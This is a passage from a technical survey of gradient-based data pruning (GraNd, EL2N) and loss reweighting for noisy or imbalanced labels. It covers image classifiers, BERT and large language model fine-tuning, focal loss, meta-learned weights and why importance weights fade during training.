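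The averaging matters because one network's score for an image depends partly on chance. One network may learn a photograph of a horse early and another may learn it late because their starting weights or the order of their data differed. Averaging cancels much of this variation, so the score depends more on the image itself. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on images selected using a single run's scores did worse than those trained on images selected using the ten-run average.

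A single run's GraNd scores had a rank correlation of about 0.75 with the ten-run average, and EL2N gave similar results. This figure overstates how well separate runs agree, because the single run is part of the average. If all runs are equally noisy, the correlation between two separate runs would be about 0.5. Paul and colleagues saw little benefit from averaging more than 10 to 20 runs.

### Results on image classifiers

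The table shows how much of each dataset Paul and colleagues could remove using EL2N.

| Dataset | Network | Share removed | Accuracy compared with the full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 50% | Slightly higher |
| CINIC-10 | ResNet18 | 40% | About the same |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet50 | 25% | About the same or 1 point lower |

The last entry is vague because the paper gives both figures. The choice of pruning method made only a modest difference to accuracy on all three datasets. At these pruning levels, the plotted accuracies, including those for random pruning, range from roughly 93% to 95.5% on CIFAR-10, 87% to 90% on CINIC-10 and 77% to 80% on CIFAR-100. Training on a well-chosen half of CIFAR-10 therefore gains about two points over training on a random half.

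EL2N also did about as well as the forgetting score, an older method that counts how often a network gets an example right and later gets it wrong. Forgetting scores normally require most of a training run, while EL2N worked after a few epochs.

Half the images were enough in these experiments, but pruning did not reduce the computation. Networks trained on half of CIFAR-10 still took all 78,000 steps, so they trained on each remaining image twice as often. Scoring the images also took ten runs of 20 epochs, as much computation as one full run of 200.

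At extreme levels of pruning, accuracy fell sharply whichever score was used. Paul and colleagues suspect that the remaining images no longer covered the data. For example, if a network quickly learns to recognise ordinary side views of cars, nearly all such pictures get low scores, and a strict cutoff removes them. The new network is then trained without these pictures, although the test set contains many like them.

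### Why the highest scores can do harm

To find out whether the highest-scoring images are the most useful, Paul and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10 by EL2N and trained on a window containing 40% of the images. Accuracy rose as they moved the window towards higher scores, until it included the very highest. The best window left out about 500 of the highest-scoring images, or 1% of the dataset. With a 50% window, leaving them out no longer helped, probably because the window contained enough ordinary images to outweigh the odd ones.

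The effect was much stronger when they shuffled the labels of a random 10% of the images. A network that has learned mostly from correct labels gives a wrong label a probability near zero, which brings EL2N close to its maximum of √2. Shuffling 5,000 labels among ten classes leaves about 4,500 of them wrong, or 9% of the dataset. If all of these rank in the top 40% and pruning keeps only that 40%, they make up 22.5% of the remaining images. If pruning keeps only the top 10%, they could make up 90%. Deleting the lowest-scoring images therefore raises the proportion of wrong labels, and deleting more of them raises it further.

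An example can have a high score even if its label is correct. In the original dataset, the highest-scoring images tended to be blurry or to show objects from strange angles or against unexpected backgrounds. Some may be the only examples of a rare kind, and a network may need to memorise them to classify similar test images. Paul and colleagues therefore suggest using accuracy on a validation set to choose both ends of the window.

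### The failed replication at initialisation

The original 2021 version of the paper also claimed that GraNd could pick out important examples before any training. This was puzzling, because an untrained network has learned nothing about the labels. Andreas Kirsch suggested at a talk by the paper's senior author that the score might simply follow the size of the input, and he tested this in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?* (Kirsch, 2023).

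His argument starts from a linear softmax classifier, where the gradient norm is ‖δ‖ times the input norm, as with examples A and B. Before training, ‖δ‖ is nearly the same for every image, so the gradient norms differ mainly because the input norms do. The input norm depends on how far the pixels are from average, so a ranking by GraNd would mostly separate very bright, very dark or high-contrast pictures from bland ones.

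Deep networks need not behave like this, so Kirsch measured the correlation on CIFAR-10 with three implementations of ResNet-type networks. GraNd at initialisation correlated strongly with input norm in all three. He then pruned the dataset using two of them, an updated version of the original code and a fast one that trains in 12 epochs. Neither GraNd at initialisation nor input norm beat random pruning, and in the fast implementation GraNd at initialisation did worse. GraNd after 20 epochs, or after one epoch in the fast implementation, worked about as well as EL2N and gave results similar to those the original paper had reported for GraNd at initialisation.

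The cause was a bug in Flax, the software library Paul and colleagues used. Their code was meant to load the network saved at step 0, but Flax treated 0 as a missing step number and loaded the latest saved network instead. The scores "at initialisation" had therefore come from trained networks. Flax's developers fixed the bug in April 2021, but Paul and colleagues didn't know about it and didn't rerun the experiments. When they later ran their code with the old software, they got the original results again, as one would expect if the bug caused them.

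Paul and colleagues issued a corrected version in March 2023 that withdraws the claim and credits Kirsch with finding the error. The results for EL2N and for GraNd after some training still stand, and Kirsch reaches the same conclusion in the published version of his study. A few passages that should also have been withdrawn remain in the corrected version. The discussion still mentions pruning "sometimes even at initialization", and an appendix still includes favourable results for GraNd at that stage.

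### Fine-tuning BERT

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2022) found in *BERT on a Data Diet* that useful scores emerge later in fine-tuning than in training from scratch, even though fine-tuning starts from a pretrained network. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, on two classification tasks. In AG News, the model sorts news articles by topic. In MNLI, it classifies whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They calculated GraNd only for the new, randomly initialised output layer, so their GraNd is the logit gradient norm times the feature norm.

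Selecting data by scores from the first steps of fine-tuning could work worse than selecting at random. On MNLI, the labels of the selected examples were extremely unbalanced. This could happen if a barely trained classifier gave almost every example the probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). EL2N would then be 0.73 for examples with label 1 and 0.86 for the rest, so the ranking would sort examples by label instead of difficulty. With classes of equal size, keeping the top 70% would delete 90% of class 1.

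AG News gave acceptable scores after 500 steps, but MNLI took longer, so Fayyaz and colleagues settled on one full epoch for both (3,750 steps for AG News and 12,272 for MNLI). On AG News, the top-scoring examples beat a random selection even when they kept only a small share of the data. On MNLI, the top-scoring examples did worse than random until the share reached 60%. Keeping only the top-scoring examples did not match the accuracy of the full dataset on either task, but results improved when they also removed the examples with the highest scores. After they cut the top 4% and the bottom 30% of MNLI, the remaining 66% gave better accuracy than the full dataset. On AG News, 67% of the data came close to the full dataset.

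The top of the ranking contained many apparent errors. One of the highest-scoring AG News articles reported the kidnapping of a CNN producer in Gaza and had the label "Sports". Its score was 1.413, just below the maximum of 1.414.

### Pruning pretraining text

For text, EL2N averages the length of the logit gradient over the tokens in a sequence. In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared it with perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it is high when the model predicts a text poorly. The researchers scored 7.6 billion tokens of filtered web text, kept the bottom, middle or top of each ranking, and trained new 124-million-parameter models on the text they kept.

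For both perplexity and EL2N, keeping the texts with middling scores worked best, and keeping the easiest texts worked poorly. Training on the middle half by perplexity lowered the new model's test perplexity by about 1% compared with training on everything. Pruning by EL2N did no better than random pruning, although it took far more computation.

But the comparison was uneven, because the perplexity scores came from a model with 52 billion parameters and the EL2N scores from models with 124 million. With half the data kept, perplexity's advantage over EL2N was 1.33%. Replacing a 124-million-parameter scoring model with the 52-billion-parameter one improved perplexity pruning by 2.2%, so the larger model could account for the whole advantage. After fine-tuning on six language-understanding tasks, the best EL2N-pruned model beat the best perplexity-pruned model on every task. Several of these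 differences were within the noise, though, and EL2N's results on one task ranged from 62% to 69% depending on how much data was kept. The experiment shows that EL2N from a small model isn't worth computing for pretraining, but it doesn't show that perplexity is the better score.

### Pruning fine-tuning data for current language models

A strict cutoff can fail badly in tests on larger models. In *Speculative Coreset Selection for Task-Specific Fine-tuning*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on three tasks. The table gives their results for translation from Kazakh to English, measured by ROUGE-L, the overlap with a reference translation. CCS uses EL2N but draws examples from every range of scores. STAFF, the paper's method, does the same with gradient norms from a smaller model of the same family, then uses the target model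 to decide how many examples to take from each range.

| Model | Share removed | Random | GraNd | EL2N | CCS | STAFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7b | 20% | 61.0 | 60.2 | 61.1 | 61.6 | 62.4 |
| Gemma-7b | 90% | 53.7 | 40.3 | 44.9 | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| Llama-2-13b | 20% | 60.6 | 58.7 | 60.0 | 61.2 | 62.0 |
| Llama-2-13b | 90% | 52.1 | 35.5 | 42.8 | 53.6 | 54.8 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20% | 64.8 | 64.4 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
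| Mistral-Nemo | 90% | 58.4 | 44.9 | 51.9 | 59.2 | 60.3 |

In translation, with 90% of the data pruned, GraNd scored 13 to 17 points below random selection. CCS used the same scores as EL2N and stayed slightly ahead of random, so the main problem is keeping only the top-ranked examples. The collapse occurred only in translation. At the same level of pruning on biomedical questions and dialogue summaries, EL2N stayed within one point of random and GraNd within three. Translation data often contains mismatched sentence pairs, which would rank at the top and may explain the collapse, but Zhang and colleagues did not check for this.

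In *Data Whisperer*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) kept even less of the data, between 1% and 10%. They tested Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-Nemo on mathematics problems, dialogue summaries and biomedical questions. GraNd beat random selection in 19 of 27 comparisons, and EL2N did in 11. But GraNd lost by larger margins than it won by, so on average it scored only 0.2 points above random selection. EL2N scored 0.7 points below it.

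Scoring with GraNd took 102% to 111% as long as fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on the entire dataset, because GraNd first fine-tunes a model on all of it. The paper's own method avoids that fine-tuning by putting a few training examples into the model's prompt and measuring how well the model then answers other questions. The method took 3% to 25% as long as full fine-tuning and beat random selection in all 27 comparisons.

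*Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, November 2026) tested five measures of difficulty other than GraNd and EL2N on Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. One of them, low confidence in the correct answer, is close to EL2N because both depend mainly on the probability of the labelled class. On three sets of multiple-choice questions, random selection was often the best method and rarely far behind when it wasn't.

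Pandia and colleagues attribute this to coverage. They clustered the training examples by the model's internal features and measured how far each selected subset's distribution over the clusters was from the full dataset's. This distance had a rank correlation of −0.71 to −0.90 with accuracy. But they pooled subsets of 1% to 75% of the data, and smaller subsets tend to have both poorer coverage and lower accuracy, so part of the correlation would appear even if coverage had no effect.

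A second, more convincing experiment divided 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a broad mixture of instructions, into one cluster for each example to be selected, then picked an example at random from each cluster. The table compares this selection with others for OLMo 2 7B. HumanEval tests programming.

| Selection | MMLU, 5% kept | BBH, 1% kept | HumanEval, 25% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest perplexity | 61.0 | 11.5 | 31.4 |
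| Lowest confidence | 61.6 | 45.2 | 29.5 |
| Random | 61.2 | 47.4 | 37.5 |
| One per cluster | 62.6 | 48.6 | 40.2 |
| Full dataset | 62.2 | 48.5 | 45.9 |

Selecting by clusters was not always best. With 5% of the data, it led to a HumanEval score of 31.8, compared with 36.5 for random selection. Still, the difficulty scores failed in much the same way as GraNd and EL2N did on translation.

Newer gradient-based selectors do not rely on the norm alone. *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026) normalises its gradient score for uncertainty and reports that this was more robust than the other gradient scores tested. Because gradients are sensitive to wording, *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) uses only layers that stay influential when the prompt is reworded, and combines the gradient ranking with one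 based on meaning.

### Choices in practice

Scores are useful only once the network has learned the easy examples, and that point depends on the task. In Marion and colleagues' experiments, a scoring model that had seen 14% of its training data gave almost no signal, while one that had seen 55% worked about as well as a fully trained one. A quick check is to count the labels among the top-scoring examples. If one class has almost vanished, as in the early steps on MNLI, it is probably too soon to score. But the fine-tuning before scoring can be skipped if the selection covers all score ranges. When Zhang and colleagues did this with Gemma-7b, results were at most 1.5 points below STAFF's.

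Networks trained from scratch need about ten runs, but pretrained ones need fewer because they all start from nearly the same weights. In the BERT study, EL2N scores from one run had a correlation of 0.93 with the average of five runs, and scores from two runs had a correlation of 0.97. The first figure implies a correlation of about 0.83 between two separate runs. It may not be necessary to train networks just for scoring, since Paul and colleagues got equally good scores from nine networks they had already trained while searching for a learning rate and weight decay. Scores also carry over between architectures, so a ResNet18 can score data for a VGG13, another convolutional network.

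Which end of the ranking to cut depends on how much data will remain and how clean it is. With clean labels and mild pruning, deleting the lowest-scoring examples is enough. With noisy labels or heavier pruning, the highest-scoring examples should go too, and both cutoffs should be chosen on a validation set with checked labels. Selecting the middle of the ranking is now a standard baseline when examples are ranked by perplexity, and *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) uses the 30th to 60th percentiles. For very small subsets, easy examples may be better still. The 1% that *Data Whisperer* selected had lower perplexity than the full dataset.

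A single cutoff for the whole dataset can remove most of a class, so it is safer to set a quota for each class, source or cluster and rank examples only within each group. Even with quotas, selecting by score may be no better than selecting at random. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025), taking the top examples by a gradient-based score gave the worst results. Balancing them by class helped a lot, but the results were still worse than random selection on all three datasets. Pandia and colleagues found that taking the highest-perplexity example from each cluster was no better than picking one at random.

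The random baseline should therefore have the same quotas as the pruned set, or any gain from balancing will be attributed to the score. It should also have the same size and number of training steps, and be repeated with several random draws to show how much results vary by chance. Training on the full dataset is a second baseline, needed because scoring can take longer than one full fine-tuning run. If scoring takes as much computation as 1.05 full runs and each run on the pruned tenth takes 0.1, pruning saves computation from the second run onwards. Training on a random tenth saves computation from the first run, so scoring is worthwhile only if it gives better accuracy.

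## Changing example weights for noisy or imbalanced labels

Mislabeled examples usually end up with a low p_y, where cross-entropy gives the most weight, so they can account for much of the gradient late in training.

In the IMAE paper, Wang and colleagues measured the consequences by training a ResNet56 on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the training labels replaced by wrong ones. They trained it for 100,000 steps, or about 256 passes through the data. The percentages in the table are from the end of training.

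| Loss | Test accuracy | Wrong labels learned | Correct labels learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 63.3 | 75.0 | 96.2 |
| Mean absolute error | 66.9 | 8.1 | 74.3 |
| Improved MAE | 81.5 | 6.5 | 93.1 |

Test accuracy under cross-entropy peaked at 81.6% before the network memorised the wrong labels, compared with a peak of 82.2% under improved MAE. Stopping cross-entropy training at its peak would therefore have closed most of the gap, although finding that peak requires some correctly labelled validation data. With the smaller ResNet20, however, peak accuracy was 3 points higher under improved MAE than under cross-entropy.

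MAE avoided the wrong labels but also missed a quarter of the correct ones. Improved MAE keeps the peak weight at p_y = 0.5 but changes the curve to

w = exp(T · p_y(1 − p_y))

with T = 8 for noisy labels. Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the curve's higher variance. But multiplying every weight by a constant also raises the variance, and they found that this didn't help, so the shape of the curve must matter.

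The shapes differ most when p_y is very low. At p_y = 0.001, an example has 1/250 of the peak weight under MAE and about 1/7 under improved MAE. This fits Ou and Zhang's explanation that MAE underfits when there are many classes because its weights start out too small. On CIFAR-100 with clean labels, test accuracy was 8.2% with MAE and 69.2% with improved MAE.

### Choosing a weight curve directly

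In *Derivative Manipulation*, Wang and colleagues skip the loss function and design the weights themselves:

1. Choose a curve w(p_y) that says how much weight an example should have.
2. Calculate the cross-entropy logit gradient δ as usual.
3. Multiply δ by w(p_y) / (2(1 − p_y)). Its L1 norm is then exactly w(p_y), and its direction is unchanged.

Their main curve is

w = exp(β · p_y^λ · (1 − p_y))

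For positive β, the weight peaks at p_y = λ/(λ + 1), so λ = 0 gives the most weight to the hardest examples, λ = 0.5 gives the most to those with p_y near 0.33, and λ = 1 gives improved MAE. A larger β makes the peak sharper, while β = 0 gives every example the same weight at the logits.

With λ = 1 and β = 8, A's weight is exp(8 × 0.7 × 0.3), or 5.4, and B's is exp(8 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 2.1. The multipliers are 8.9 for A and 1.14 for B, which gives

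δ_A = (−2.68, 1.79, 0.89)

δ_B = (−1.03, 0.68, 0.34)

B's logit gradient goes from three times the size of A's to 0.38 times. The Jacobians are unchanged, so B's full gradient norm falls from 60% of A's to 8%. Changing λ to 0.5 moves the peak towards B, and the weights become 7.4 for A and 9.7 for B.

The next table gives test accuracies on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet44. Random noise replaces a label with any other class. Related-class noise swaps labels between two similar classes in each group of five, so a swap rate of 40% makes only about 16% of all labels wrong.

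| Weighting | Clean | 40% random | 60% random | 40% related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.0 | 53.2 | 42.1 | 60.3 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 63.6 | 58.6 | 50.6 | 58.7 |
| Mean absolute error | 8.2 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| Equal weights, β = 0 | 67.2 | 50.9 | 44.4 | 60.4 |
| Derivative manipulation, λ = 0.5 | 69.3 | 61.0 | 52.9 | 60.8 |
| Derivative manipulation, λ = 1 | 69.2 | 54.7 | 43.9 | 63.3 |

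The row for equal weights (β = 0) is relevant to the dispute over why MAE resists wrong labels, because it suggests that treating examples equally is not enough to provide this resistance. With 40% random noise, equal weights did worse than cross-entropy. The same happened on CIFAR-10, where equal weights reached 56% and cross-entropy 74%.

Wang and colleagues recommend moving the peak to a higher p_y as noise increases. The CIFAR-100 results only partly support this, because λ = 0.5 beat λ = 1 at every level of random noise. Clothing1M contains about a million shopping photographs, roughly 38% of them with wrong labels. On this dataset, derivative manipulation reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for generalised cross-entropy and 71.7% for cross-entropy. Wang and colleagues used a single random seed throughout, so differences of about a percentage point may be due to chance.

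### Wrong, rare and hard examples

Derivative manipulation assumes that a low p_y is a sign of a bad label. Wang and colleagues tracked p_y during training on CIFAR-10 and found that, under their method, it rose for correctly labeled images but hardly rose for mislabeled ones. Under cross-entropy, a low p_y becomes a less reliable sign as training goes on, because the network eventually learns most of the wrong labels too.

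A low p_y can also mean that an example is rare or difficult. Suppose a dataset of animal photographs has 50 correctly labelled pangolins and 50 cats labelled "dog", and the network gives all 100 labels a probability of 0.05. A curve that depends only on p_y gives the pangolins and the mislabelled cats the same weight. Lowering that weight reduces the effect of the wrong labels but slows down learning about pangolins, and raising it does the reverse.

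In *GradTail*, Chen, Casser and colleagues (2022) try to separate these cases by comparing the direction of each example's gradient with that of a running average over the data. If the two are nearly perpendicular, the network can probably learn the example without undoing what it has learned from others, so the method raises the example's weight. If they point in opposite directions, the example may be noisy or incompatible with the rest, so the method raises its weight less.

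They tested this on artificial data with 10,000 points from one class and 400 from another that partly overlapped it. The method treated most of the small class as noise. It selected points from both classes along the boundary between them for extra weight. Gradient direction therefore helped find informative points but did not reliably distinguish rare examples from noisy ones.

### Explicit weight times implicit weight

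Multiplying an example's loss by a constant a multiplies its logit gradient by a. Its effective weight at the logits is therefore

effective weight = a · ‖δ‖

A correction for class imbalance can be much stronger than intended if it ignores the implicit weights from the gradient norm. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples of a common class with p_y = 0.98 and 100 of a rare class with p_y = 0.2. Under cross-entropy, the L1 weights add up to 400 for the common class and 160 for the rare class. Multiplying the rare class's weights by 100 to make up for its size raises its total to 16,000, which is 40 times that of the common class.

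Focal loss uses an explicit weight that depends on the prediction. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017) introduced it for networks that locate objects by classifying a huge number of candidate boxes, nearly all of which contain only background. The loss is

ℓ = −(1 − p_y)^γ · log p_y

The factor (1 − p_y)^γ shrinks the loss on easy examples, and a larger γ shrinks it more. Because this factor itself changes with p_y, the gradient has an extra term. Differentiating both parts shows that focal loss multiplies cross-entropy's δ by

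(1 − p_y)^γ − γ · p_y · (1 − p_y)^(γ−1) · log p_y

With focal loss at γ = 2 and p_y = 0.5, the loss is a quarter of its cross-entropy value, but the gradient is 60% of its cross-entropy value. At p_y = 0.1, the loss is 19% smaller than with cross-entropy, while the gradient is 22% larger. Treating the factor (1 − p_y)^γ as a constant when computing the gradient would make example B's weight 27 times example A's, but the correct ratio is about 15.

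Focal loss has a large effect in detection. With 100,000 background boxes at p_y = 0.99 and 100 difficult boxes at p_y = 0.1, the sizes of the output gradients under cross-entropy add up to 1,000 for the background boxes and 90 for the difficult ones. Under focal loss with γ = 2, the totals are 0.3 for the background boxes and 110 for the difficult ones.

Emphasizing hard examples is risky when they are mislabeled. On CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels, *Derivative Manipulation* lists 74% accuracy for focal loss and 80% for its own method, although the focal loss figure comes from an earlier paper. Focal loss also did slightly worse than ordinary training on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Chen and colleagues measured 76.2% accuracy for focal loss, 76.8% for ordinary training and 77.2% for their direction-based weights.

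### Weighting by how common a gradient size is

Li, Liu and Wang (2018), in *Gradient Harmonized Single-stage Detector*, set weights according to how many other examples have a similar gradient. For each candidate box, they calculate the size of the output gradient, g = |p − y|, where y is 1 if the box contains the object and 0 if it doesn't. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into M equal bins and count the boxes in each. If there are N boxes in total and R in a given bin, every box in that bin gets an explicit weight of

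N / (M · R)

So boxes in crowded bins get low weights. In a fully trained detector, Li and colleagues found a huge number of very easy boxes, few of medium difficulty, and somewhat more very hard ones. They regard the very hard boxes as outliers because even a trained network gets them wrong, and they want to reduce the influence of these boxes too.

The table applies the formula to 1,000 boxes and ten bins. The last two columns give each group's share of the summed gradient sizes.

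| Boxes | Number | g | Explicit weight | Share under cross-entropy | Share after harmonising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 36% | 3% |
| Medium | 40 | 0.55 | 2.5 | 18% | 35% |
| Very hard | 60 | 0.95 | 1.67 | 46% | 61% |

The explicit weights in each occupied bin add up to 100, but the gradients don't add up to the same amount in every bin, because each weight is multiplied by g. Reweighting reduces the contribution of the very hard boxes relative to the medium ones, but raises their share of the total because it reduces the weight of the easy boxes so much.

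Focal loss has a fixed curve, whereas harmonising recalculates the weights for every batch. A running average of the bin counts keeps one unusual batch from changing them too much. On COCO, a standard detection benchmark, the harmonised detector scored 41.6, which was 0.8 points above one trained with focal loss. The harmonised detector also used a harmonised loss for box positions, and the harmonised classification loss alone was only slightly better than focal loss. Li and colleagues acknowledge that g is not the gradient norm over all the parameters.

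A method from November 2025 divides by the size of the error itself. Tong, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Flow Map Distillation Without Data*, train a student network to generate an image in one step, using a teacher that needs many. One objective compares the student's direction of movement with the teacher's along the path from noise to image. Their difference, Δ, is the gradient at the student's output. They multiply it by

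1 / (‖Δ‖² + ε)^k

where ε is a tiny constant and Δ has first been scaled for the number of image dimensions. The resulting gradient size is about ‖Δ‖^(1−2k). At k = 0.5, every sample therefore has nearly the same weight, and at k = 1 a sample with twice the error has half the weight.

A second objective corrects the overall distribution of the student's images. The table gives FID, which measures how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better.

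| k | First objective alone | Both objectives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.91 | 43.53 |
| 0.5 | 11.71 | 10.58 |
| 1 | 12.40 | 5.58 |

Reducing the weight of large errors made little difference when the student had only one objective, but it lowered FID by 38 points when the student had both. Tong and colleagues suspect that the two objectives sometimes conflict and that shrinking the largest gradients of the first objective reduces the conflict.

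### Weights learned from a small clean set

A small set of examples with trustworthy labels can show which gradients are useful. *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (2018) considers a trial step in which example i has weight wᵢ:

θ_trial = θ − η Σᵢ wᵢgᵢ

If g_v is the average gradient on the clean set, a small increase in wᵢ lowers the clean loss at the rate η g_v · gᵢ. The method therefore makes wᵢ proportional to this dot product, sets negative values to zero, and rescales the weights in the batch to sum to one.

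The earlier photographs C and D had equal gradient norms, but their dot products with the gradient of a test image labelled 1 were 1.38 and −1.02. If that image were the clean set and C and D were the batch, C would get all the weight and D none.

The norm still affects the update. If two examples' gradients make the same angle with g_v but one is twice as long, the example with the longer gradient gets twice the explicit weight. That weight multiplies the longer gradient, so the example contributes four times as much to the update.

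*Meta-Weight-Net* (2019) trains a small additional network that takes an example's loss and outputs a weight. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Data Weighting via Class-level Gradient Manipulation*, describe its training as a repeated loop:

1. Make a trial update to the classifier with the current weights.
2. Adjust the weighting network to lower the trial classifier's loss on clean examples.
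3. Return to the original classifier and make the real update with the new weights.

For cross-entropy, the loss and p_y determine each other, so Meta-Weight-Net learns a curve over p_y, while derivative manipulation uses one set by hand. Meta-Weight-Net gives a rare example and a mislabeled one the same explicit weight if their losses are equal. *CMW-Net* (2022) addresses this by making the learned curve depend on the class as well.

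Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, worked out how such weights change during training. They analysed very wide networks with two classes, squared error and one adjustable weight per example, limited to between 0 and 1. Each weight changes approximately in proportion to

uᵢ Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) uⱼ

where u is prediction minus label, the sum runs over the clean examples, and K is the dot product of the gradients of two outputs. This is the dot product of example i's full gradient with the sum of the clean examples' gradients.

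Zhang and colleagues proved that if K is positive for images of the same class and negative otherwise, training goes through three phases. First, the weights of correctly labeled examples rise to 1 and those of mislabeled examples fall to 0. The weights then stay there while the network learns the clean set. Once the clean loss is nearly zero, the uⱼ are also nearly zero, so almost nothing keeps the weights in place and the mislabeled examples can regain some weight. In an experiment with handwritten digits, they regained it slowly.

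Zhang and colleagues also propose a method that needs less compute because it skips the trial update. It raises an example's weight if the example's features just before the last layer resemble those of clean examples with the same label, and lowers the weight if they resemble those of clean examples with other labels.

### A separate weight for each class

If a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", a gradient step on it raises the logit for "dog" and lowers those for "cat" and "bird". Lowering the logit for "bird" is correct, but reducing the weight of the whole example weakens that correction too. Chen, Zheng and colleagues therefore multiply each entry of δ by its own weight, choosing the labelled class's weight so that the entries still sum to zero.

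Suppose B's label is wrong and it really belongs to class 2. Its original gradient is (−0.9, 0.6, 0.3). With weights of 0.1 for class 2 and 1 for class 3, the weight for class 1 must be 0.4, and the gradient becomes

(−0.36, 0.06, 0.30)

The step now hardly lowers the correct class's score, but it lowers class 3's score as much as before. It still raises the score of the wrongly labelled class, but by less. Unlike the methods that multiply δ by a single number, this method changes the direction of δ.

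Chen, Zheng and colleagues used the Meta-Weight-Net loop to learn these class weights from 1,000 clean images. The table gives test accuracies averaged over five runs with random label noise.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 40% noise | CIFAR-10, 60% noise | CIFAR-100, 60% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.4 | 77.9 | 46.9 |
| Ordinary training, then fine-tuning on clean images | 84.7 | 78.4 | 47.1 |
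| Dot product with clean gradient | 84.7 | 80.0 | 36.0 |
| Meta-Weight-Net | 86.5 | 81.1 | 50.2 |
| Class-level weights | 88.1 | 84.1 | 53.3 |

The clean images were much more useful for setting weights than as extra training data. On CIFAR-100, however, the runs varied so much that class-level weights may have beaten Meta-Weight-Net by chance. Ordinary training did far better here than in the IMAE experiment, where it ended at 63.3% with 40% noise. Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained a smaller network for only 80 epochs, which probably gave it less opportunity to memorise the wrong labels.

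### Why explicit weights can fade

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that explicit weights may have little effect on the final network. They trained classifiers to tell cats from dogs with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, the weights had no clear relationship to that number, and every network had a test accuracy between 80% and 85%.

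The networks also agreed on individual images. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, while networks that differed only in their random seed agreed 78% of the time. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the label for each weighting was a majority vote over nine seeds, which removes some of the randomness.

The fading comes from the way implicit weights shrink. Let Δ now stand for an example's logit margin, as in Ou and Zhang's analysis. Once the network is confident, 1 − p_y is approximately exp(−Δ), so a tenfold explicit weight gives an effective weight proportional to

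10 · exp(−Δ) = exp(−(Δ − ln 10))

Raising the example's margin by ln 10, or about 2.3, cancels a tenfold increase in its weight. An example with p_y = 0.999 and a weight of 10 has about the same effective weight as one with p_y = 0.99 and a weight of 1.

A shift of 2.3 matters less as the margins grow. In a simplified model, two examples each have their own parameter, equal to their margin Δ, and the loss is exp(−Δ). If both margins start at zero, an example with weight w has a margin of ln(1 + wt) after training time t.

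| Training time | Margin with weight 1 | Margin with weight 10 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 1.92 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 1.33 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 16.1 | 1.17 |

The ratio matters because multiplying every logit by the same number doesn't change which class has the highest logit. As the ratio approaches 1, the weighted network makes the same classifications as the unweighted one.

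Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved a version of this for linear classifiers that can separate the training data. With any weights that stay between fixed positive limits, the boundary approaches the one farthest from the nearest examples. The weights affect how quickly this happens. The remaining difference shrinks only as 1/log t, where t is training time, so the weights can still matter for a long time. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle, although BERT fine-tuning usually lasts three or four.

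Weights that change during training can also lose their effect. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* for squared error in linear models with more parameters than examples and in very wide networks. ERM (empirical risk minimisation) here means ordinary unweighted training. In the linear case, every update is a combination of the training inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one set of parameters reachable through such updates fits every example exactly, so weighted and unweighted training end at the same point.

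The proof requires each weight to converge to a positive value. The weights that Zhang, Holtz and colleagues studied can fall to zero, which removes an example from training, so the result doesn't cover them. The result doesn't cover derivative manipulation either, because that method's multiplier on cross-entropy grows without limit as p_y approaches 1.

### When explicit weights keep their effect

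Weights matter most when the network cannot fit all the data or stops training before it does. Xu and colleagues showed that if a linear classifier can't separate some of the examples, the weights on those examples permanently shift the boundary. A network with enough parameters can usually separate even mislabeled data, and Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of weights still faded when 5% of the labels were wrong.

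Early stopping keeps the margins small enough for a shift of 2.3 to matter. But Zhai and colleagues cite tests on real data where reweighting methods did not clearly beat ordinary training, even with early stopping.

L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, also limits the margins. Byrd and Lipton found that it restored some of the effect of example weights, while dropout, which has no such penalty, did not. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), how much of the effect returns depends on settings unrelated to the weights. The penalty must also be strong for the weights to matter. Zhai and colleagues proved that if a regularised wide network still reaches a squared-error training loss below ε, its predictions differ from those of ordinary training by at most an amount proportional to √ε. In their test with six images of digits, the final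 parameters were the same with and without example weights at a penalty of 0.1, but differed at a penalty of 10.

Batch normalisation also preserved part of the effect, but Byrd and Lipton could not establish why. Removing examples of one class had a lasting effect on how often the network predicted that class, and weighting the loss to compensate for the removed examples did not restore the balance.

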